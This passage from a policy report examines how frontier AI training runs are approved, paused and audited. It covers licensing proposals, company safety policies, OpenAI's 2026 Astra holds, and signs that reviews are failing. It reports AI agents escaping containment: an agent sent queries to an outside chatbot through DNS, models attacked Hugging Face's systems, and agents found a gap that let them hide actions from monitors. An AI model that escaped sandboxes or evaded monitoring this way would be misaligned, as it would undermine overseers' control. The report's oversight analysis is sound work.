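Campaigners have also focused on the stages after training. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups sent a letter asking the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The groups wanted more testing before models are used internally or externally, but their minimum demands did not include permission to train. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described another ARI proposal,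 under which companies would tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. These disclosures would help officials judge whether a forecast relies on an outdated trend.

### A training licence modelled on aircraft certification

The most detailed plan for a training licence is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the process that American regulators use to certify new aircraft. It imagines a Federal AI Administration that approves models above 10^26 FLOP at several stages. A company first reports how much compute it plans to use. If the run is large enough, a board of officials and independent experts decides whether training may start, based on an application with five parts:

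- the model's design, its training data and how the company plans to use it
- the exact compute and a schedule for each stage of training, including RL
- predicted test scores for checkpoints throughout the run, with a range around each
- the safety measures, which must handle somewhat more capability than the company predicts
- the security of every data centre and other place that will hold the model

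The regulator sets the security requirements according to the predicted capabilities and checks the protections before training starts. It can inspect the company, demand its data and bring in outside experts. During the run, the company tests the checkpoints and compares the scores with its predictions. If a score falls outside the predicted range, it has to revise its later predictions. If the new predictions are much higher, it has to strengthen its protections. The board can also pause the run if the new figures would probably have led it to refuse permission at the start.

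At the example run's halfway point, the range would be 54% to 72%. A checkpoint that scored 75% would be above that range, and the company's new prediction for the finished model would be above the capability threshold, so the board could pause the run until the security was ready.

The plan is meant to reward honest forecasts. A company that predicts too much capability pays for protections it doesn't need, while one that predicts too little risks a pause. But the risk of a pause discourages low forecasts only if the pause is long enough. Suppose the company could save $50 million by predicting a low score and skipping the security project, with a 31% chance that a checkpoint exposes the error. A 30-day pause would cost $104 million in idle chips, for an expected cost of $32 million, so the company would gain by predicting too little. A nine-month pause, long enough to do the security work,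 would cost $946 million, for an expected cost of $293 million, so the company would do better to start the project early.

A company could also predict such a wide range that no result would fall outside it. *Certified Safe* allows wide ranges for unusual models but expects the company to narrow them during training. Basing the security requirements on the top of the range would be safer, because a wider range could then only make the requirements stricter. The example run's final range of 59% to 79% extends above the 75% threshold, so the company would need the stronger security from the start.

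To save time, the company and the regulator would agree on the tests for release while training was under way. Salvador accepts that a first version might cover only release, with training permits added once models became more attractive to thieves. By the end of 2026 this has arguably happened, since companies hold unreleased models whose hacking ability they consider too dangerous for general use.

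### From a notice to a permit

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments phase in a permission requirement. Companies would first tell the government about planned frontier runs. As the risks grew, they would also have to submit a structured case that each run was acceptably safe, covering expected capabilities, security arrangements and testing plans. Outside assessors could comment on this case or write the assessment themselves. Eventually a regulator would have to find the assessment adequate before the run could start, as already happens with rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

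Each step would give officials practice before they had to make harder decisions. They could read 20 safety cases without the power to refuse any, check the forecasts against the finished models, and learn which arguments were reliable. But the danger may grow faster than the regulator's experience, and Belfield expects the full set of institutions to take years or decades.

A permit system also needs a way to find companies that train without a permit. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive anonymous reports on how heavily the chips are used. Another idea is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with a run that nobody reported. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was calculating. Inspectors could later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

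Belfield's strongest means of enforcement is restricting access to chips. A company that refused oversight wouldn't be allowed to collect enough of them for a frontier run. This depends on frontier models still needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if better methods reduced that need, and the low training compute of many leading models in 2026 makes this a real problem.

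*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight things that companies could report before a frontier training run. Belfield wrote the paper for companies that had made the Seoul commitments, but a law could use the same list.

| Information | Entry for the example run | Why the company might not publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Training lasts 121 days from launch | Competitors could guess the release date |
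| Compute | 3×10^26 FLOP, plus up to 3×10^25 for RL | It gives away costs and likely performance |
| Training data | 5×10^13 tokens, with dangerous biology filtered out | Good data is valuable, and copyright owners might sue |
| Expected capability | 70% on the dangerous-capability test, against a threshold of 75% | Competitors learn how good the model may be |
| Checks during training | A stop at 6.7×10^25 FLOP unless the new security has passed | Details could help an attacker |
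| Place, owner and power supply | 72,000 chips, with the site's address and source of electricity | It gives away costs and identifies a target |
| Security | The level in place, and one control due on day 27 | Thieves learn about the gap |
| Testers | Named internal and outside teams, with 500 hours for the outside experts | Short or poorly funded testing would look bad |

Governments can check these entries against each other. The example company's chips can do about 3×10^26 FLOP in 121 days. If it reported the same chips and dates but only 10^26 FLOP, officials should ask what the chips would be doing for the other two thirds of the time.

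Belfield thinks the paperwork would be a small burden, because a company planning a frontier run already has this information. The need for secrecy is the more serious objection, and Belfield would address it by having the company disclose less to the public than to the government. For instance, the company could announce that its security met its own commitments and tell only the government which RAND level it had reached. The location may be hard to hide anyway, since a very large data centre and its gas turbines are visible in satellite images.

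### Outside review without a licence

Governments have so far preferred voluntary arrangements for reviewing development. In the United States, these first covered model releases. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the government was negotiating standards for releasing advanced models, following an executive order in June. By the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a White House commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes this commitment as self-regulation. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

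An auditor hired on that date can't have reviewed a run that started in the autumn. What the auditors are asked to check will determine whether they see plans for future runs. An audit of last year's compliance would provide very little evidence of whether the example run's security will be ready by day 27.

OpenAI's September guidelines recommended giving auditors access, which comes closer to outside review of training. But senior staff keep the vetoes, so an auditor who finds a serious fault has to persuade the people whose work it affects.

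The British government also relies on cooperation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that risks were now appearing earlier, during development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. It offered to work with developers on technical practices that could later become formal standards, but said it was not trying to impose requirements. The prime minister had promised in September to work towards secure and suitably transparent development of the most capable systems.

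AISI has useful experience for this work. For example, it has tested the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally by attacking them, and much the same systems have to catch misbehaviour during an RL run. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI can't legally compel companies to share their models. It relies on their goodwill, so it has little room to criticise a company that might respond by withdrawing access.

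### Is permission worth the cost?

The best argument for requiring permission is that the company doesn't bear most of the harm from a stolen model, so it can ignore the public entirely when deciding when to build protections. The company also can't rewrite a regulator's conditions when a deadline becomes inconvenient, as it can with its own safety policy.

A permit requirement could also help careful companies. Anthropic, for example, won't commit to SL4 security on its own. If every company needed that level of security to get a permit, none would fall behind a domestic competitor by adopting it.

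But few people outside the companies can judge a capability forecast, and the companies pay such people better than governments do. The regulator would be small by government standards. If ten companies each start two frontier runs a year, and eight officials spend three months on each run, it needs about 40 reviewers, or 140 if each company also has five major RL runs a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting leading technical staff despite lower pay. However, a regulator also has to keep such staff, and some will want future jobs at the companies whose plans they are judging.

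The example company would lose about $630 million in idle chips if it waited six months for a regulator's approval. American drug regulators take six to ten months to review a new drug. The company would do better to apply when it approves the budget and send the final forecast a month before launch, after the small-scale tests. The regulator would then have about 30 days to review the forecast, the same time American drug regulators have to review an application for human trials.

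The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Under the first American system for approving new drugs, set up in 1938, officials had only 60 days to reject a drug before it was approved automatically. An understaffed regulator will let dangerous runs through if a missed deadline counts as approval, and will hold companies up if it counts as refusal. A missed deadline should probably count as refusal only when the company hasn't shown that its security works, since security is the easiest part for an inspector to check.

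Applications would also contain secrets, and an agency that held every leading developer's designs and lists of security gaps would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Salvador replies that aviation regulators hold expensive aircraft designs without regularly losing them. That record is encouraging, but a list of weaknesses in a data centre is much easier to use than an aircraft design. Inspectors could read the most sensitive parts of an application at the company and take away only their conclusions.

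Requiring permission would probably favour large firms. If an application costs $5 million, it equals about 1% of the cost of the example run, but half the budget of a company spending $10 million. A compute threshold would exempt the smaller company, but not one trying to become a serious competitor. The same application would add nearly 4% to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. Salvador suggests subsidies for smaller firms. Established companies also have an advantage because regulators will find it easier to approve a larger version of a familiar model than an unfamiliar design.

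Companies might also move their training abroad. A government can still refuse to let them sell the resulting model at home, as the EU can with models trained elsewhere, but that won't protect the weights in a foreign data centre. Belfield proposes an agreement under which countries could import advanced chips only if they had an approved oversight system. A few companies control many steps in making such chips, so the agreement might work for a while. It would be weak against a country that can make its own chips, and a strict permit system at home could help that country catch up.

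These objections are strongest when a regulator has to judge whether a forecast is right, and weaker when it only has to check that a security control works, that the company has listed everyone who can copy the weights, or that the software stops a run at the agreed limit. For now, it seems reasonable to require notification at budget approval, followed by a risk assessment and an outside review before launch. The regulator could refuse permission if the company failed to put in place the protections its own forecast called for. For the example run, it could approve the start on condition that training stops at 6.7×10^25 FLOP, and send an inspector on day 27 to check whether the new control has passed its test.

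## What companies have promised and done before training

The law doesn't yet require permission to start a training run, so each company decides by its own rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published frontier safety policies, which describe in some detail what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous but contain very little about the conditions for starting a large run.

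### Rules for starting and rules for stopping

Most of the companies' promises are stopping rules, which let a training run begin but halt it if a model crosses a capability threshold before the protections are ready. METR describes the common form as a commitment to halt development if "capabilities of concern emerge" before the company can put suitable protections in place. A starting rule, by contrast, keeps a run from beginning until some condition holds, such as a passed security test.

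A stopping rule depends on the tests that trigger it. Suppose the example run crosses its threshold on day 80, at 2×10^26 FLOP. The team tests one checkpoint on day 60, finds nothing alarming, and next tests the finished model on day 121. The company would then hold dangerous weights for 41 days before anyone had a reason to stop. Testing every ten days would shorten that gap, though a thorough test of a frontier model can take weeks.

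Under a rule that applies before training starts, the company would have to put the security measures in place first or not begin the run. It would have to rely on a forecast, so it would sometimes delay a run that would have been harmless.

### What the four policies require

| Company and policy | Before a large run starts | Once a model crosses a threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | No condition tied to the run, though ASL-3 protections must stay in place | No unconditional promise to pause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
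| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts a Critical model | At Critical, development halts until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No stated condition | Recommended security levels for each capability | Internal governance councils |
| Meta, February 2025 | No stated condition | At Critical, Meta stops development | Senior leaders |

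OpenAI comes closest to a rule on when a training run may start, because it requires safeguards "during development" even for models that it forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI can make that forecast before a run starts, so on a natural reading it shouldn't start a run that it expects to produce a Critical model until the safeguards are ready. But the rule has no effect if nobody makes the forecast, and OpenAI's framework doesn't clearly require one before each run.

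In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause further development or deployment, or take extra precautions, if a model approached a dangerous capability before protections were ready. The 2025 version recommends the security levels described earlier. Both versions depend on test results from a model that already exists.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* has the bluntest rule, requiring the company to "stop development" if a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes on Meta's list and the company can't reduce the risk enough. A few experts keep access to the model, and Meta must protect it against theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The commercial condition is a large loophole, since a company can easily decide that an expensive protection is impracticable.

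### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic used to have a much stricter rule. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and attached protections to each level. If Anthropic's ability to build stronger models got ahead of its protections, the company had to pause training until the protections caught up. Anthropic also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, but later dropped that promise.

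The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the commitment to pause more specific. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic couldn't provide it, the company would monitor its next model during pretraining and pause if that model became as capable as the first. The new version also added an exception under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to cross a threshold without comparable protections, as long as Anthropic openly acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

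In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts several of the most demanding protections, such as security at roughly SL4, in the second group. Anthropic said it would still delay development if, in its own judgement, it was ahead of its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

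Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests were less clear-cut than it had hoped in 2023, so months could pass in which nobody could show whether a model was above or below a threshold. Governments had acted slowly. Some protections might also be impossible for a single company to achieve, and RAND's assessment of SL5 supports this.

Competition was the reason that attracted the most attention. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes the policy's warning that one developer pausing while others continued without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan told Time that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead.

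Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, saw the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. Painter also worried that without a fixed threshold at which a company must stop, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Outsiders also have little reason to trust a promise that a company can withdraw once it becomes burdensome. Anthropic made the promise when none of its models was close to needing a pause, and withdrew it after it began treating its models as ASL-3. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports instead, which don't stop a training run but do help outsiders argue with the company. METR's reviews of these reports have exposed real disagreements.

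In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily postponed a pretraining run, which is roughly what its old policy might have required. The decision is reassuring about the company's managers at the time, but nobody could have counted on it in advance.

### Does it help if only one company pauses?

When one company pauses, the others still have their models. Suppose four companies hold equally dangerous weights, and each has an 8% chance a year of having them stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 28%. If one company holds back until its own risk is 2%, that chance falls only to 24%.

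A company that pauses also earns less, its safety researchers have to study weaker models than the ones causing concern, and lawmakers may stop listening to it. If a careless competitor takes its place at the front, the pause could even increase the total risk. This last effect is the hardest to establish because it depends on what the competitor would have done without the pause.

The usual reply is that all four companies can make the same calculation. The risk stays at 28% if they all act on it, but falls to about 8% if they all improve their security. Even if only one company improves its security, as in the example, the total risk falls by a sixth, a large reduction for a delay of a few months. If that company has no rivals at its level, the same improvement cuts the total risk from 8% to 2%.

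The length of the pause matters too. A company with a three-month lead can wait six weeks and still be ahead. An open-ended pause is much harder to defend, and Anthropic's 2023 promise could have led to one if the missing protection had taken years to build. The argument about rivals therefore seems to me—

at least for short delays—weaker than Anthropic made it. It could justify a promise to pause on condition that the main competitors do the same, with the terms published in advance.

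The other three companies' policies also take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's change because the other developer must already have acted. But it still allows safeguards to weaken gradually, since a company could keep its own only slightly more protective than those of its least careful competitor.

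Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's threshold has a similar exception because it covers only models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Once a competitor's model can enable the same catastrophe, Meta's model arguably no longer crosses the threshold.

Companies could avoid the problem by slowing down together. Anthropic called for a global pause in June 2026, according to Axios. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called on behalf of OpenAI for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. The same week, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had used a staff meeting to discuss a possible voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be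 difficult. OpenAI has also argued for combining joint action by companies with government measures that change companies' incentives. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on perplexity, a more specific version of the idea.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first had to apply its rule for Critical models in August 2026. A model has Critical hacking ability if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

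On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert judgement and several days of internal tests. It tightened security and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

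OpenAI put the first protections in place while it was still unsure whether Astra was Critical, 25 days before it confirmed that classification on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

If OpenAI had forecast before training that Astra might become Critical, its framework would have called for safeguards from the start. Neither of its August announcements mentions such a forecast. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI didn't expect the result or expected it and didn't have all the safeguards ready.

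### The run OpenAI held back

OpenAI slowed or stopped several kinds of work because of the Astra finding and because its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access |
| 7 August | Announced the Astra finding and paused Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules |
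| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in RL on its latest models meant for release, and a continuing hold on its largest planned RL run |
| 28 August | Restarted the held run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 18 November | Published its account of how it manages risk from training to release |

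The hold on the largest RL run is the closest public example of the kind of review described here. During the hold, OpenAI carried out smaller training runs and tests to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend. Shevlane and colleagues had proposed much the same procedure in 2023. OpenAI's other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

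OpenAI's reasons went beyond the Critical rule. Astra's hacking ability called for tighter security, but OpenAI also wanted better evidence about behaviour throughout training, and wrote that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The old thresholds still applied on 3 September, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the first model to reach Critical under the Preparedness Framework.

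In the meantime, OpenAI had something like a starting rule for individual research projects. Any work that ran model-written code needed stronger isolation, and a single breach was not supposed to be enough to reach the internet. Work involving Astra had to meet the strictest requirements. Work that fell short stayed paused until engineers had moved it to a safer environment, and they gave priority to safety and alignment research. This test is stricter than anything in the published framework because it applies before work resumes and doesn't depend on a new capability result.

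Monitoring was another requirement. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored model. If the example company spent its whole RL allowance, worth about $42 million, on monitored attempts, the monitoring would cost roughly another $8 million. A company can afford that but might be tempted to save the money if nobody required monitoring.

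OpenAI reported that it "restarted" the held run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. "Restarted" implies that the run had already begun, but OpenAI had described it as a planned run in the announcement. It is unclear from the public record whether OpenAI paused a run already under way or delayed one that hadn't started.

It also doesn't give the date the hold began. OpenAI started treating the July break-in as a security incident on 5 July, so if the hold followed from that, it lasted at most 54 days. Idle chips would cost the example company up to $187 million over that time. OpenAI presumably lost less relative to its size, since it kept some of its research going.

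### The second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, OpenAI had another containment failure. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent working on a training task that involved searching found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. The work stopped after two and a half hours.

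Unauthorised internet access seems to deserve a highest-priority alert. If it got one, staff took far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI's August rule allowed, even though detection was quick.

OpenAI later said the wider pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, but KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, places the decision to halt development within hours of a 25 September disclosure about agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Perhaps OpenAI stopped some work on the 20th and the rest several days later. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that only OpenAI could judge.

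OpenAI used the pause in training to attack its own barriers with teams of AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between supposedly separate tasks. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing the previously unknown flaws the agents found. This is a sensible way to test containment because the agents have abilities similar to those of the models being contained, though the next model may still find something they missed.

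KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* confirms that the work that resumed included RL training of the most advanced models. So the August run had gone ahead by the end of that month, and OpenAI was doing frontier RL again from October. The reports on the September pause don't identify the August run as one of those that stopped, or show whether it has finished.

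### What outsiders could not check

OpenAI announced the hold publicly, which few companies have done, but it didn't publish the evidence that led it to resume training. Outsiders don't know how large the run was, what results the smaller runs had to produce, or who approved the restart. They also can't be sure which model the run was for. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the paused training included work on both Astra and future versions.

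Without a published pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether the smaller runs could have led to a refusal. OpenAI may have restarted because the results were excellent, or because it decided it had waited long enough. Either way, outsiders would have seen a short hold followed by a restart.

Two outside evaluators, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, had carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reported in October that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. An independent check would have been especially useful because monitoring was one of the protections OpenAI was strengthening while the run was on hold.

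The case shows that a leading company can hold back a valuable run for a matter of weeks without a government order or an agreement with its rivals. OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, as the most capable model it had made widely available. That counts against the claim that any pause by one company is ruinous, but it is much weaker evidence about a nine-month delay. The hold also came after a serious incident, when carrying on as usual would have damaged OpenAI's reputation.

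### The November account

OpenAI describes its current practice most fully in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. Before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence isn't good enough.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. The models may not have finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. Research can also involve larger systems than any customer uses. OpenAI gives the example of a group of 10,000 agents it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids.

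OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. If its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, training stops automatically. Staff can also order a central system called Control Room to cut off a model's output, which it does within 35 seconds, even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in their own program. The output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

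The automatic stop is probably the more important improvement. In September, two and a half hours passed before the work stopped, most of it after a person had started investigating. A faster switch wouldn't have helped much while people were still deciding whether to use it.

These measures control a run that is already under way. The reviews come when a model leaves the research stage, so the example run would reach its first one at about day 121, when the team wanted to give the finished model to staff. The isolation rules would apply from the first day, but the account doesn't describe a decision about whether to start the run. OpenAI's September guidelines would partly address this, but only for RL runs.

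## How reviews fail and how the failure shows

A company can hold every review its rules require and still start a run it should not have started. An auditor can later compare dated documents, such as drafts of the forecast, training logs, chip contracts and emails. Most of the common failures leave a trace in at least one of them.

### A forecast kept just under the threshold

Two modest changes to the assumptions cut the example run's chance of crossing its threshold from 69% to 20%, so a team can get a lower figure without falsifying anything. The auditor should ask for every draft of the forecast, with the date and reason for each change. Honest corrections usually move the figure in both directions. If every change lowers it, and the changes stop once the forecast is safely under the threshold, the team was probably choosing assumptions to get the result it wanted.

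The auditor can also compare past forecasts with results. If the forecasts are fair and their errors independent, about half the models should beat their central forecast, and the chance of five in a row doing so is 1 in 32. Most AI forecasters have underestimated models too, so a string of underestimates doesn't prove bad faith. It is more suspicious if the company forecasts harmless abilities well and underestimates only the ones that have thresholds.

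A company can also change the threshold instead of the forecast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Listing such changes is good practice, because Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. An auditor can apply the old threshold to the new model and, if the model would have crossed it, ask why the company changed the threshold.

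### One run recorded as several

Suppose the developer records the example run as four runs of 7.5×10^25 FLOP, each continuing from the previous run's final checkpoint. If the developer reviews only runs above 10^26 FLOP and counts only new compute, it reviews none of the four.

An auditor with the training logs can check which weights each run started from and add up the compute along the chain. Engineers also split runs for innocent reasons, such as a hardware fault, so the auditor needs to know whether the first run finished. The adjustments to the weights normally shrink before pretraining ends. If they were still large when the first run stopped, and the second run began with adjustments of the same size, the two were probably one run.

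A series of small RL runs is harder to judge, because each may have a real purpose of its own. The auditor can compare the latest model with the last one reviewed. If the latest model scores far higher on a dangerous-capability test, and no run in between was big enough to need a review, the rule has a loophole, whether or not anyone meant to exploit it.

### Approval after the chips are booked

OpenAI committed to launching GPT-4o before it had the safety evidence. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the May 2024 launch date, and the company invited staff to a launch party before safety testing had begun. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* describes a one-week testing period and quotes an unnamed employee who said "We basically failed at the process." The account relies on anonymous sources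 and concerns a release, but an auditor can look for the same pattern before a training run by comparing the dates of the approval, the chip contract and the first promise to customers or investors. If the approval came last, refusing it would have wasted money that the company had already committed.

Suppose the developer has expanded its cluster to 100,000 chips, which shortens the example run to 87 days. At $2 per chip-hour, each idle day costs $4.8 million. A 14-day hold costs about $67 million, or 16% of the price of the run.

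The company can lower that cost by giving the chips other work. If it moves 70,000 of them to experiments worth $1.50 per chip-hour, it recovers about $35 million, which reduces the cost of the hold to $32 million. It won't recover the full cost, because the other work is presumably worth less than the run. Otherwise the company would already have been doing it.

Losing a market lead can push the cost back up. Suppose the finished model would earn $30 million a week until a fixed date, when a rival's next release makes it obsolete. A two-week delay costs $60 million in sales. If a rival also gets to market first and takes a tenth of the customers, the company loses roughly another $150 million over the following year. The same hold could therefore cost from $32 million to about $240 million, depending mostly on what competitors do. A company several months ahead would lose much less than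 one level with its rivals.

The reviewers should have this estimate in writing, because it shows how much pressure they are under. If the company reviews the run before it books the chips, it can avoid the idle-chip cost.

### Conditions that lapse

Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the classifiers guarding against chemical and biological misuse. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively revised its assessment of that risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was still moderately reassured by the report, because Anthropic didn't have to reveal its mistakes and others might well have been worse. A company that searches for lapses will appear to have more of them, and auditors should account for this when comparing companies.

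A broken filter is easy to miss because it produces no alerts, just as a quiet day does. The example company expects its filter to flag about 50,000 conversations a day, so somebody should investigate a sudden fall to 5,000. Having staff send the filter 100 known dangerous requests every day would be safer still, because a complete failure would then show up within a day instead of after eleven months.

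Each condition on a training run should also have an expiry date, after which the run stops unless somebody has retested the protection it requires. The auditor can look for protections that the team has not tested since it moved the run to new machines or changed the software.

Some conditions are so vague that nobody can establish whether a company has broken them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. An auditor should report such wording as a fault.

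### Warnings that change nothing

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported in September that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to a Chinese summary of the article, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), the employees said OpenAI added no further security controls.

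OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers report. He added that OpenAI had slowed some AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster.

The executives answered the emails, but they responded to a question about risk by giving a release date. A count of unanswered warnings would have missed this case, so an auditor should read the replies and check whether each one disputes the risk, reduces it or openly accepts it.

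A long delay between a warning and a decision can also show that a review is failing. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who say that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. One source says a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. If that account is right, a response on that scale came more than three years after staff began raising concerns, and only after a serious incident.

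### Reviewers who depend on the people they review

On 8 October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, safety employees Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni published an open letter. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, with Korbak serving as METR's technical contact. In the letter, the three deny leaking to the press and say they believe they stayed within their mandates when dealing with outside organisations. They urge OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

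OpenAI responded that a thorough investigation had found the three fired employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

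Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not disclosed the specific reasons for the firings. Korbak says the company gave a reason only verbally, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Wang says the stated reason was opening an executive's email, using access that the IT department had been asked to remove but had not.

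The public can't tell which account is right. Companies need confidentiality rules, and OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish. An auditor with access could check whether the rules existed in writing before the three supposedly broke them, and whether OpenAI treated other staff the same way. The first check matters because the letter says policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". The auditor could also compare how many concerns staff raised before and after the dismissals. If the number fell, an anonymous survey might show whether staff had fewer worries or were afraid to report them.

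Reviewers can also lose influence in a reorganisation. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, with separate leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). That reporting line is better than one that runs through the managers of a training run, but somebody still has to combine the risks. If each leader looks at only one threshold, they might never work out the example run's chance of crossing at least one, which could be as high as 53%.

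### What METR found at Anthropic

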